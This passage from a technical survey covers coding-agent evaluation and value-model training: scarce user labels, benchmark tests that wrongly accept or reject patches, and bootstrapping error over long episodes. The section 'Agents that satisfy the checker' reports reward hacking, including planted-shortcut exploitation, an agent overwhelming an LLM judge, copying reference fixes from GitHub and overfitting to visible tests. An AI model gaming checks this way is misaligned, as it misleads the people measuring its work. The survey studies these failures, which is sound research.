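*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) reports that users rated only 1,747 of more than 36,000 sessions, with an average of 4.07 stars. Rated sessions contained more user messages than unrated ones, so a model trained on the ratings would learn from an unrepresentative sample. Ratings also measure satisfaction, which can differ from correctness, since a user may give five stars before discovering a bug. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of seven subsets of tasks.

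A patch can pass a benchmark's tests and still not be good enough to merge. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed patches without knowing who had written them. Of these, 296 were written by agents, and most of those had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 47 were human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, which shows that merge decisions are noisy. Even after adjusting for this, METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the agents' test-passing patches. They rejected some patches for poor style, and others because they broke other code or failed to fix the problem. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to feedback.

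The survival of merged code gives partial credit, but the result depends heavily on how researchers measure it. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed lines of merged code in 215 repositories and found that developers did not modify agents' code sooner than human code. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, re-analysed code from these repositories in 88 ways. When they counted each line as independent evidence, 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories found that developers changed code by the agent Devin sooner than human code. The number fell to 3 when they accounted for lines in the same repository tending to change together.

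An edit also does not necessarily indicate failure. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Sawada and colleagues in which developers most often modified agent-written files to extend their features. Waiting longer for a label has a different drawback, because the agent that produced the code may be out of use by the time the label arrives.

### A critic trained on real use

The OpenHands developers tried to train a critic despite this scarcity of labels. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, from March 2026, divides user sessions into segments, each running from a user's request to the agent's signal that it has finished. The data contained 151,837 segments from 38,241 conversations. Of these, 9,750 had a merge label and 5,349 a survival label. Survival is the share of the agent's lines that remain at the merge, so it would be 0.6 if a user had deleted 40 of 100 lines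 by then. Bugs that surface after the merge don't affect it.

To learn from the other segments, the team had OpenAI's o3 language model mark 24 behavioural features in every segment. Thirteen describe problems with the agent's work, such as skipping tests or repeating a failed action. Nine describe the user's next message, such as a correction or a request to undo the work, and two record infrastructure faults. The team did not show o3 the merge or survival outcome. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter critic to predict the features for all training segments and the outcome for the few that had one. The training data also included 4,238 runs from SWE-Gym, a set of coding tasks with tests.

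The table gives the AUROC on held-out real segments, where random guessing would score 0.5. Each critic in the last two rows was tested on the same kind of label it was trained on.

| Training | Predicting merges | Predicting survival |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Real outcomes, no features | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Real outcomes and features | 0.58 | 0.69 |

The benchmark-only critic was near random at predicting real outcomes. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between passing tests and producing code that people keep, and the features support that explanation. On SWE-bench, runs that o3 marked as incomplete passed 21 percentage points less often than other runs. In real use, runs with the same mark succeeded 1 point more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the experiment changed the kind of session as well as the label, and the benchmark-only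 critic was weak even on SWE-bench (AUROC 0.59).

The difference between the scores for survival labels (0.69) and merge labels (0.58) is also less clear than it looks. Each critic predicted its own label, so the gap may only mean that survival is easier to predict. The gap almost disappears without the features, and it depends on how the team turned survival into a pass or fail. The survival critic scored 0.69 when only complete survival counted as success in training, but 0.54 when survival of half the lines was enough.

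The team then used the critic to choose among eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. On the 148 tasks with both passing and failing attempts, the survival critic with features picked a passing attempt 73.8% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the critic without features and 57.9% for random choice. The benchmark-only critic did worse than chance, at 45.6%. On the other 352 tasks, the attempts either all passed or all failed, so the choice made no difference. Over the full benchmark, the survival critic with features raised the success rate from 73.2% with random choice to 77.8%.

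In a second experiment, the critic scored attempts one at a time and kept the first that scored above 0.5. On the same 148 tasks, this beat a random choice by 17.7 points. It needed 1.35 attempts on average, which is 83% fewer than always making eight but about a third more than a random choice, which needs only one. The benchmark-only critic also gained 12.9 points, even though it ranked attempts worse than chance, so this result is harder to interpret than the gain from choosing among eight. Both experiments measured success with SWE-bench's own tests, so neither shows whether the chosen code would survive in real use.

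### Tests that give the wrong answer

Tests can label many episodes quickly, but recent audits have found that many of these labels are wrong. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, the source of the benchmark runs in the OpenHands study. Two language models flagged tests that might reject a correct repair, and a flag counted only if an agent could write a reasonable alternative repair that the tests then rejected. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had such a fault, though the models judged which alternatives were reasonable. Two authors checked 45 of the suspect test conditions without seeing the models' verdicts, and both agreed with the models on 33.

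In one task, the issue called for a warning about an outdated feature without specifying the wording, but the hidden test required the exact sentence from the original fix. All eight runs in one batch added a warning, but only the two that reproduced that sentence passed. Such faults were most common in tasks that looked hardest. In a sample of the original tasks, 74% of those that a small model never solved had such a fault, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A value model trained on such runs would learn to predict almost certain failure on these tasks, even for an agent that repairs the bug.

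The benchmarks used to compare leading agents have similar faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of 138 audited tasks had material faults. One test required a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentioned. The rate across all 500 tasks is probably much lower, since the audit covered only tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. METR's maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch in only one of the 27 issues they checked.

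OpenAI then recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). In one task, the description specified one space but the hidden test required two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a revised version of the benchmark, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. More than half of the repairs concerned only the grading setup or the environment.

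False positives are common too. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, which rejected 19.8% of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. In one Django task, the code had to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. In SWE-Gym, Zhang and colleagues found that at least 26% of passing patches were wrong, and they could not determine whether another 37% were correct.

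### Agents that satisfy the checker without doing the task

Some false positives occur because the agent finds a way to pass without doing the task. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and in 57.1% of verdicts, the judges found that the agent's final solution exploited the task instead of solving it. Because the shortcuts were planted, this figure does not apply to ordinary tasks. Agents can also exploit checkers that use a language model. During training experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for general assistants, an agent learned to get failed runs accepted by producing output that overwhelmed the model judging it.

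Dan and colleagues report that a leading model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that it passed. When they blocked access to GitHub, the model passed only 237 of those tasks. The tests correctly accepted the copied code, but a pass was not evidence that the model could have written the repair itself.

Better protection can remove the reward for some of this behaviour. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reviewed coding runs in an environment with such protections and found that 30% overfitted to the tests the agent could see. Those runs passed 51.6% of the time, about 8 points below the overall rate. A value model trained in that environment could learn to score this behaviour lower, but one trained in a less protected environment might learn to score it higher.

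### Why more runs do not repair the labels

In the Django task, suppose many runs reach a point where the agent has left out the conversion and is about to submit its patch. All of them pass, so predicting a value of 1 minimizes the training loss, although the true chance of a correct repair is close to 0. An estimate of 0.99 would be almost perfectly calibrated against the labels, and AUROC computed from the same labels would be higher if the model ranked these runs above runs that fail. Earlier in the run, when the agent might still write either version, the estimate counts both real and false successes. Choosing the run with the highest score then doesn't protect against false successes.

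Random errors in labels are less harmful. If every label had a 10% chance of being flipped, the estimate would be 0.1 + 0.8 × P(c = 1 | s). This keeps prefixes in the right order, and an evaluator who knew the error rate could recover the true probability. But *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) notes that test errors are not random in this way, because the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that models can learn from noisy checkers, but acknowledges that its controlled experiments do not cover such persistent errors.

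Whether a language model learns to exploit a checker's error during training can depend on how consistently the checker makes it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained a model with a checker that wrongly accepted answers with a pattern involving the word "python". The model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%, according to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026). When the checker accepted such answers only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit the error.

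Collecting more runs reduces sampling error but not label error. The agent from the first section had a measured success rate of 40% over 200 runs. If one pass in five is false and the tests never reject correct work, its true success rate is 32%. With 20,000 runs instead of 200, the standard error of the measured rate would fall from 3.5 points to 0.35, but the 8-point bias would remain. A better value model would not remove the bias either, because it would only predict the measured 40% more accurately.

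In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) consider a checker that accepts all correct answers and some wrong ones, and a complete training record that contains no other information about correctness. They prove that no method using only this record can tell whether any accepted answers are wrong, because the record would look the same if they were all correct. The proof does not rule out finding errors by other means, such as reading the code or running new tests, which bring in new information.

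Running the agent to the end doesn't solve the problem either if the same checker scores the result. Zhang and colleagues encountered this problem when they added tests that caught about a quarter of the false positives in their training tasks. The trained agent's benchmark scores did not change detectably, but the benchmarks' own tests also accept false positives, so the scores could not have shown whether the agent wrote fewer wrong patches.

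An evaluator can estimate the bias by checking a random sample of passing runs by hand. Suppose 320 of 800 runs pass, and an audit of 100 passes finds that 20 are false. The estimated success rate falls from 40% to 32%, with a standard error of about 2 points. Finding false negatives requires a similar audit of failed runs. This work is slow. In Dan and colleagues' study, engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspected faults in 200 tasks.

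## How bootstrapping errors grow with episode length

A value model trained with bootstrapped labels learns each estimate from a later one, so errors can spread back from the end of an episode to its beginning. Over 100 steps, even an error of two percentage points per step can make the first estimate useless.

### From step errors to value errors

The simplest case is a deterministic chain, in which the agent always takes the same action at a given prefix and the environment always responds in the same way. The Bellman residual at step t is the gap between the estimate there and the reward plus the next estimate. (It is the TD residual with its sign reversed.)

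eₜ = V(sₜ) − rₜ − V(sₜ₊₁)

The value error is the gap between the estimate and the true value, written V^π:

εₜ = V(sₜ) − V^π(sₜ)

On a chain, the true values satisfy V^π(sₜ) = rₜ + V^π(sₜ₊₁). Subtracting this from the first equation leaves eₜ = εₜ − εₜ₊₁, so the value error at one step is the residual there plus the value error at the next step. The same substitution works at every later step until the end of the run, where the outcome is known and the error is zero:

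εₜ = eₜ + eₜ₊₁ + … + e_{H−1}

The value error therefore equals the sum of all later residuals. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, point out that this holds for any critic at any stage of training. Suppose a run passes, so the true value is 1, and the last three estimates are 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98. Each residual is −0.02, and they sum to −0.06, which is the error in the 0.94 estimate.

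In a run of 100 steps with residuals of about 0.02, the error at the start depends on how the residuals combine. If they are independent and as likely to be positive as negative, they partly cancel, and the error is typically √100 × 0.02 = 0.2. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 100 × 0.02 = 2.0. A critic whose output stays between 0 and 1 can be wrong by at most 1, and 50 steps with same-sign residuals are enough for it to give a value of 1 to a run that is certain to fail.

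The value error grows with the square root of the horizon if the residuals are independent, and in proportion to the horizon if they all have the same sign, which is the worst case. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking*, a 2026 paper on robot control, proves that the value error is at most the number of chained bootstraps times the largest error per bootstrap. To keep the error at the start of a 100-step run to 0.05, a developer needs residuals of about 0.005 if they are independent, but 0.0005 if they share a sign.

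Residuals can easily share the same sign. Xu and colleagues give the example of a critic whose estimates shrink slightly towards zero during training. If each estimate ends up 1% below its label, a guaranteed success 100 steps away gets a value of 0.37, the same as with a discount factor of 0.99. Errors grow more slowly than the square root of the episode length if neighbouring residuals usually have opposite signs. A lookup table with a separate entry for every state would have no residuals after enough training, but a neural network trained for a limited time always has some.

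Discounting limits the build-up of error because distant residuals count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, independent residuals of 0.02 add up to a typical error of at most about 0.14, no matter how long the episode is. However, the discounted estimate is no longer the probability of a pass.

When the agent or the environment behaves randomly, the identity holds on average. The value error at a prefix is then the expected sum of later Bellman residuals over the agent's possible continuations. Each residual is an average over what might happen next.

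### One-step and 64-step targets compared

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) used a combination lock to test whether errors accumulate in this way. The lock is a chain of states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent loses one point per step until it reaches the end, so the true value of each state is minus the number of steps remaining.

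One experiment compared a critic trained with one-step targets to one trained with 64-step targets, on locks with 256 to 4,096 states. Both critics had to learn the same true values, and each used whichever of two data sets suited it better. On the longest lock, information about the end takes about 4,096 bootstraps to reach the start with one-step targets, but only 64 with 64-step targets.

The two critics had similar training errors, but the one-step critic had much larger value errors, and its success rate fell faster as the lock grew longer. Its errors also increased with distance from the end, as the identity predicts. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower updates of the target copy helped little or not at all. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some untested combination of settings might still work, but the 64-step critic did well with the default network.

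### Why longer targets are not always better

An n-step target includes n real rewards before it uses an estimate, but those rewards result from the logged actions. If the evaluated policy would have acted differently, the target reflects the wrong actions. Suppose a developer changes the agent in the Django example so that it always makes the broad search, which has a value of 0.7. Whenever a logged run makes the narrow search instead, which has a value of 0.3, a target that passes through that step is on average 0.4 too low.

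Xu and colleagues put both sources of error into one approximate law for the start of the episode:

(typical error)² ≈ (H/n) × L + (1 − 1/n)² × H² × A²

Here L is the mean squared residual of the n-step targets, and A is the average advantage of the logged actions the targets span. The first term is the accumulated residuals, which shrink as n grows because there are fewer bootstraps. The second term is the bias from logged actions that the target policy would not take. If the target policy is close to optimal, each inferior action lowers the target and no other action offsets the drop, so this bias grows in proportion to the horizon.

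The table applies the law to a 100-step episode with L = 0.0004, which corresponds to residuals of 0.02. It keeps L the same for every n, although longer targets are usually noisier.

| Steps per target (n) | Logged actions cost nothing | Each costs 0.001 on average | Each costs 0.005 on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

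The longest targets are best when the logged actions are as good as the policy's own. But if each logged action lowers the chance of success by half a percentage point, one-step targets are best, even though their typical error is 0.2.

Xu and colleagues added wrong actions to the data for a combination lock by replacing between 0.2% and 2.2% of the later actions in each 64-step window. At the lowest rate, 88% of the windows had no mistakes, and at the highest, 25% had none. With clean data, the one-step critic's error grew about a thousandfold as the lock went from 512 to 4,096 states, while the 64-step critic avoided this growth. Adding any wrong actions made the 64-step critic fail badly but did not affect the one-step critic.

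The thousandfold increase is far more than the law predicts. If the residuals stay the same size, an eightfold longer chain should raise the error by a factor of 2.8 when they are independent, or 8 when they share a sign. The residuals must therefore have grown, perhaps because every critic had one million updates regardless of the length of the lock. The lock is also an unusually harsh test of long targets, because one wrong action near the end throws away thousands of steps. A language agent that runs an unnecessary command usually loses much less.

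### Remedies and their costs

A moderate n is the simplest compromise, but the best choice depends on the data. In *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to cross a large maze, a task that takes thousands of steps and gives a reward only at the goal. The humanoid never succeeded with one-step targets. Its success rate was 38.4% with four-step targets, the best fixed length, and 6.1% with 64-step targets.

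Action chunking also shortens the chain, by having the critic score several consecutive actions as a single decision. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) calculates that chunks of h actions reduce the factor by which errors accumulate from 1/(1 − γ) to 1/(1 − γʰ). With γ = 0.99 and eight actions per chunk, the factor falls from 100 to about 13. But the agent has to commit to all eight actions before it sees the result of the first, which would rarely suit a language agent that needs the output of one command to choose the next.

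Xu and colleagues' own method, a gated backup, varies the length of the target. At each logged action, the critic compares that action with N alternatives sampled from a model of the logged behaviour. If the logged action scores at least as high as the best alternative, the target continues through it. Otherwise the target stops there and uses the critic's estimate. On the combination lock, the gated backup gave lower errors than both fixed lengths at every horizon. On six groups of simulated robot tasks, its average success rate was 74%, compared with 49% for eight-step targets. Of its targets, 77% covered a single step, and none covered more than six.

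The gate needs N extra action samples and critic evaluations for every logged step. In the running example of 200 runs with up to 100 steps each, sampling four alternatives per step would produce up to 80,000 actions, although the agent would not have to execute them. The gate also relies on the critic's ranking of actions, so if the critic ranks them wrongly, the gate will extend the wrong targets.

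Abraham and colleagues keep the one-step target and add penalties based on inequalities. Acting optimally from now on must be at least as good, on average, as following the logged actions for a while and then acting optimally. One penalty raises the estimate for an earlier state if it is lower than the logged rewards plus a later estimate. Another lowers a later estimate if it implies a better result than acting optimally from the start. The penalties raised the success rate in the humanoid maze to 75.7% and made each update only 4.7% slower.

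The inequalities hold on average, but the method applies them to single runs, which biases its estimates when outcomes depend on chance. If even the best policy passes only half the time from some prefix, a pass pushes the prefix's estimated value towards 1, but a failure does not lower it by as much. In tests with random disturbances added to the robot's actions, the method still did at least as well as one-step learning.

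Most of this evidence concerns how well robots performed, and a critic with inaccurate values can still guide a robot well. The last two methods also have a more basic problem for evaluation, because they don't estimate the value of the existing agent. The gate estimates the value for an agent that picks whichever of several actions the critic scores highest, and the inequalities describe an optimal agent. To find out how often an existing agent passes, an evaluator needs a value that accounts for all of that agent's usual mistakes.

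A less demanding measure is to change the order of training. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports lower errors when training updates the estimates used as targets before the estimates that depend on them. In tests with up to 2,048 steps, the benefit grew with the horizon. Changing the order reduces the errors that bootstrapping passes back, but estimates still depend on later ones.

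### Why a low training loss proves little

Small Bellman residuals don't guarantee accurate values. Developers may still use them to judge accuracy, because they can measure residuals on any stored run but usually don't know the true value. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why this can mislead them.

Errors of the same sign cancel in the residual. Suppose an undiscounted critic is 0.1 too high at every prefix of a 100-step run. The residual is zero at each of the first 99 steps because the estimates before and after the step are wrong by the same amount. Only the last step, which compares the critic's estimate with the real outcome, has a residual of 0.1. The average residual is therefore 0.001, a hundredth of the value error.

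Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, with a discount factor γ, the average absolute value error is at least the average absolute Bellman error divided by 1 + γ and at most that Bellman error divided by 1 − γ. If the average Bellman error is 1 and γ = 0.99, the value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. At the lower end, the value errors alternate between 0.5 and −0.5, which gives a Bellman error of 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5 ≈ 1. At the upper end, every estimate is 100 too high, which gives a Bellman error of 100 − 0.99 × 100 = 1. In tests on single runs of a simulated robot, different training methods came close to both limits.

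The second reason is that data sets are incomplete. Fujimoto and colleagues consider a data set with a single transition from one state to another, where all rewards and hence all true values are zero. If the estimate for the first state is C and the estimate for the second is C/γ, the residual on this transition is zero for any C. The data don't show what happens after the second state, so they can't correct its estimate. The same can happen with agent runs that a developer cuts off at step 50 and labels by bootstrapping. A critic that gives 0.9 to every prefix would fit every recorded step perfectly, even if the agent always failed later.

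Fujimoto and colleagues also compared three ways of training a critic for five simulated robots. Bellman residual minimization adjusts the estimates on both sides of each step to bring them closer together. Fitted Q-evaluation trains the earlier estimate towards a label from a frozen copy of the critic. The Monte Carlo method trains the earlier estimate towards the return the robot obtained.

When the evaluated policy collected the one million transitions, residual minimization had the smallest Bellman errors and Monte Carlo had the largest, but residual minimization usually had the largest value errors. The gap widened when a noisier version of the policy collected the data, as the humanoid robot results show. Value errors in the table are fractions of the average true value.

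| Training data | Residual minimization: squared Bellman error | Residual minimization: value error | Fitted evaluation: squared Bellman error | Fitted evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated policy's own runs | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Slightly noisy policy (0.1) | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| Very noisy policy (0.5) | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On the noisiest data, residual minimization had a Bellman error thousands of times smaller than fitted evaluation but a value error six times larger. Fitted evaluation's training loss was no better as a guide to accuracy. The Bellman error tracked the value error when Fujimoto and colleagues looked at one training method at a time on the policy's own data. A developer may therefore find it useful for monitoring a single method, but cannot use it to tell which of two methods gives better values.

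Randomness makes the loss even harder to interpret. In the Django example, even a perfect critic has a mean squared one-step error of 0.03, which is 75 times the 0.0004 that a real residual of 0.02 contributes.

### When the estimates diverge

So far the residuals have been small, but under some conditions bootstrapping can make the estimates grow without limit. This can happen when bootstrapping is combined with function approximation (a model that generalizes across states instead of storing each value separately) and off-policy data, a combination Sutton and Barto call the deadly triad. A value model combines all three if a developer trains it on an old agent's runs with bootstrapped labels to predict how a new agent will do.

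Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain the problem with an example that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy devised in 1997. A model with a single weight w gives the value w to one state and 2w to the state that follows it. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is zero. If training updates only the first state, its one-step label is γ × 2w, and the weight changes in proportion to:

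2γw − w = (2γ − 1)w

Whenever γ is above 0.5, each update pushes the weight further from zero, because raising the first estimate also raises the second, which raises the label again. With γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, the weight grows by 9.8% per update and is more than 10,000 times its original size after 100 updates.

Removing any one of the three conditions stops the weight from growing in this example. If training visits both states as often as the evaluated policy does, the updates to the second state bring the weight back to zero. If each state has its own stored value, raising one does not raise the other. With a Monte Carlo label, the target is the real return of zero, so the update is proportional to −w and the weight shrinks.

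Large neural networks are less fragile than this example suggests. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained critics on 57 Atari games with 336 combinations of settings. The largest possible value was 100, and they counted any estimate beyond that as soft divergence. It occurred in 94% of runs with ordinary one-step Q-learning, but in only 21% when the same method used ten-step targets. Some estimates rose above a million, but none grew without limit, and most later returned to the possible range. With ordinary Q-learning, soft divergence was more common in larger networks (67%) than in small ones (53%).

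More recent methods still carry this risk. In the humanoid maze, where no true value can be above zero, Abraham and colleagues found that 14 of 15 one-step training runs produced positive average value estimates, some above 900. Limiting a critic's output to the range from 0 to 1 would hide such a failure, because the estimates could only cluster near one end of that range.

Training on the evaluated agent's own runs (on-policy data) helps but does not guarantee stability. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that one-step learning converges on such data if the model is linear. Neural networks are not linear, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) cites an example in which training diverged even with on-policy data.

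### Overestimation from taking a maximum

Q-learning, like Mendes and Ritter's web-search model, builds its labels from the highest estimate among the possible next actions. Some estimates are too high by chance, and taking the maximum tends to select them.

Suppose four actions are equally good, and the estimate for each has an independent error spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. The average error is zero, but the highest of the four estimates is on average 0.06 too high. The general formula, which Thrun and Schwartz derived in 1993, is:

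overestimate = γε(m − 1)/(m + 1)

where m is the number of actions and ε is the largest possible error. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, prove that the errors need not be random or independent for this to happen. If the actions have equal true values and the errors average to zero without all being zero, the maximum is always too high.

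Taking the maximum over estimated action values turns errors of mixed sign into overestimates, which add up over a long episode. An overestimate of 0.06 at each of ten successive steps becomes 0.6 at the first step. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by using one critic to choose the best action and another to estimate its value, since the second critic is unlikely to overestimate the same action. A common version avoids the need for a separate second critic by using an older copy of the first, but the copy shares some of the errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the correction as only partial.

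Overestimates can also persist when the policy that collects the data differs from the one being evaluated. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied robots whose training data came from a planner, while the critic estimated the value of a simpler policy without the planner. They compared the critic's estimates with the average return over 100 real episodes. The estimates were 15% too high for a simple hopping robot, 231% for a trotting dog, and 746% and 2,159% for two humanoid tasks. They argue that the planner avoided situations the simpler policy would get into, so the data lacked the examples needed to correct the critic's errors there.

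### A fixed agent on its own runs

Much of this trouble comes from learning about one policy from another's data, or from trying to find the best policy. An evaluator often has the easier task of predicting a fixed agent's results from that agent's own runs. If it trains on Monte Carlo labels, which are observed returns rather than value estimates, errors cannot pass backwards through the labels. Training this way also avoids bootstrapping, which is one of the three parts of the deadly triad, and takes no maximum over estimates that could inflate the values.

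The bias from logged actions also disappears, because the agent itself chose all of them and their advantages average to zero by definition. A target can then run to the end of the episode without a gate.

The training loss becomes more informative too. For a prefix with true value V^π, the expected squared error against the real outcome is:

V^π(1 − V^π) + (V − V^π)²

The first part is luck, which no model can remove, and the second is the squared value error. At a true value of 0.4, a perfect model has an expected loss of 0.24, and a model that is off by 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.25. A model's loss alone is a poor measure of its accuracy, but if two models predict the same large set of new runs, the one with the lower average loss has the smaller squared value error on average. Comparing their Bellman errors would not show which model has the smaller value error.

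Final outcomes have higher variance than one-step labels. At a value of 0.4, it takes 96 independent outcomes to reach a standard error of 0.05, about eight times as many samples as with one-step labels in the Django example. But one-step labels need fewer samples only if the later estimates are correct, and in a pass/fail task those estimates can only be learned from the outcomes at the end. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) notes that the benefit of bootstrapping remains hard to analyse in theory, despite strong practical evidence for it.

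Monte Carlo labels have an advantage in long episodes when the outcome is pass or fail. Their variance has a fixed upper limit regardless of episode length, while bootstrapping errors can grow with every step. For example, 100 independent residuals of 0.02 typically add up to an error of 0.2, which is about as large as the standard error of an average over only six outcomes. This advantage is weaker in tasks that give a reward at every step, because the variance of the total return can then grow with episode length.

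The number of labels can make estimates look more precise than they are. The running example has up to 20,000 labelled prefixes but only 200 independent outcomes, since all the prefixes of a run share its result. A large model can memorize which runs passed, so a developer has to test it on whole runs held out from training. Monte Carlo labels also don't cover situations that the agent never reached in its 200 runs.

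## Which states the training runs cover

Almost every prefix in a language agent's new run is absent from the training runs, so a value model can score it only by generalizing from other prefixes. How well it generalizes depends on how closely the training runs resemble what the evaluated agent will do, and on which differences between prefixes the model can detect.

### Why text prefixes almost never repeat

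Suppose an agent has ten options at each step of a 20-step episode. There are 10²⁰ possible sequences of actions, and 5,000 stored runs contain at most 5,000 of them. If the agent chose each option with equal probability, a new run's actions would match the start of some stored run 99% of the time after three steps, 39% after four, 5% after five and 0.5% after six. After all 20 steps, the chance would be about one in 2 × 10¹⁶.

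Real agents choose some actions more often than others, which makes repeats more likely. An agent that took its most common option 90% of the time would follow the same 20 steps in 12% of its runs, but the same 100 steps in only about 3 runs in 100,000. A language agent also has far more than ten options, because each action is a passage of text and any change of wording produces a different prefix. Even at temperature 0, the two Django runs from the first section soon diverged. Command output also varies, for example in timestamps and the names of temporary files.

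Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that in a large state space, each state will most likely appear at most once in the data. For language agents, the main exception is the starting prefix of a task that the agent attempts several times. A lookup table would hold a single 0 or 1 for nearly every other prefix and no value for new ones.

### Measuring coverage

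The standard measure of coverage compares how often the evaluated policy and the data visit each combination of state and action:

C = max over (s, a) of d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

Here d(s, a) is the share of the evaluated policy's steps that take action a in state s, and μ(s, a) is the same share in the data. Theorists call C the concentrability coefficient. If the data come from the evaluated agent, on tasks from the same pool, C is 1. If the evaluated agent does something the data-collecting agent never does, C is infinite.

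C compares probabilities, so it can be 1 even when no prefix in the new runs matches a stored one. It limits how much the average error can grow when the agent changes. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) shows that the mean squared error over the evaluated policy's visits is at most C times the mean squared error over the data. A typical error of 0.05 on the data can therefore grow to at most 0.1 when C is 4 and at most 0.5 when C is 100.

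In the Django example, the old agent makes a broad search a quarter of the time. If the new agent always makes one, the ratio is 4 at that step and carries over to every later prefix, where later differences between the agents multiply it. If the new agent always takes an action that the old one takes half the time, the ratio after 20 such steps is 2²⁰, or about a million.

This multiplication happens because a prefix contains the whole history. Jiang and Xie describe an environment with one state and two actions that both lead back to it. If both actions are equally common in the data, C is at most 2 for any policy, however long the episode. In a tree where every sequence of actions leads to its own state, no data set can cover all policies well. With 10²⁰ complete sequences, at least one must make up 10⁻²⁰ or less of the data, and the ratio is at least 10²⁰ for a policy that always follows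 that sequence. Text prefixes form such a tree, so a developer can hope to cover a particular agent but not every possible future agent.

A weaker measure works with features, the numbers by which a model represents a state and action. If the value is a weighted sum of features φ, the data only need to cover the combinations of features that matter to the evaluated policy:

C_lin = φ̄ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ̄

where φ̄ is the average feature vector over the evaluated policy's visits and Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the data. Suppose half the data have the features (1, 0) and half have (0, 1), while the evaluated agent always produces (0.5, 0.5). The data never contain that vector, so C is infinite, but C_lin is only 1. If the second feature were zero throughout the data, C_lin would be infinite too, because nothing in the data would determine its weight.

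C_lin concerns only the average, so it can support an estimate of an agent's success rate. Jiang and Xie point out that accurate values for individual states require a stricter version that covers every direction in which the policy's features vary. An evaluator who wants to stop individual runs needs this version.

### Realizability and completeness

Coverage describes the data. Two further conditions describe the model class, the set of all value functions that the model could represent with some setting of its weights. Realizability means that the true value function is in the class. Completeness means that the class also contains the result of every backup, the operation that replaces each estimate with the average one-step label:

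(Tf)(s, a) = average of r + γf(s′, a′)

The average is over the possible next states s′ and the policy's next actions a′. Completeness requires that if f is in the class, Tf is too.

With Monte Carlo labels, realizability is enough for the model to fit the labels' average, because that average is the true value. With bootstrapping, the labels are built from the model's own early, inaccurate estimates, so the model also has to be able to represent the average of those labels. If it can't, each round of training introduces a new error.

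The Tsitsiklis and Van Roy example from the previous section, with estimates w and 2w, satisfies realizability because w = 0 is exactly right, but it does not satisfy completeness. Suppose the second state repeats forever. A backup then gives both states the value 2γw, which the model can't represent unless w = 0. If the data contain both states equally often, the closest fit changes the weight from w to 1.2γw, so with γ = 0.99 the weight grows by about 19% per round. It diverges even though C is below 2, and even with unlimited data and exact fitting.

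A larger model may not help, because enlarging the function class can break completeness. Completeness requires the class to contain the backup of every function in it, so adding a function without its backup violates the condition. In ordinary prediction, by contrast, enlarging the class can only bring its best member closer to the truth.

### When good features and apparent coverage fail

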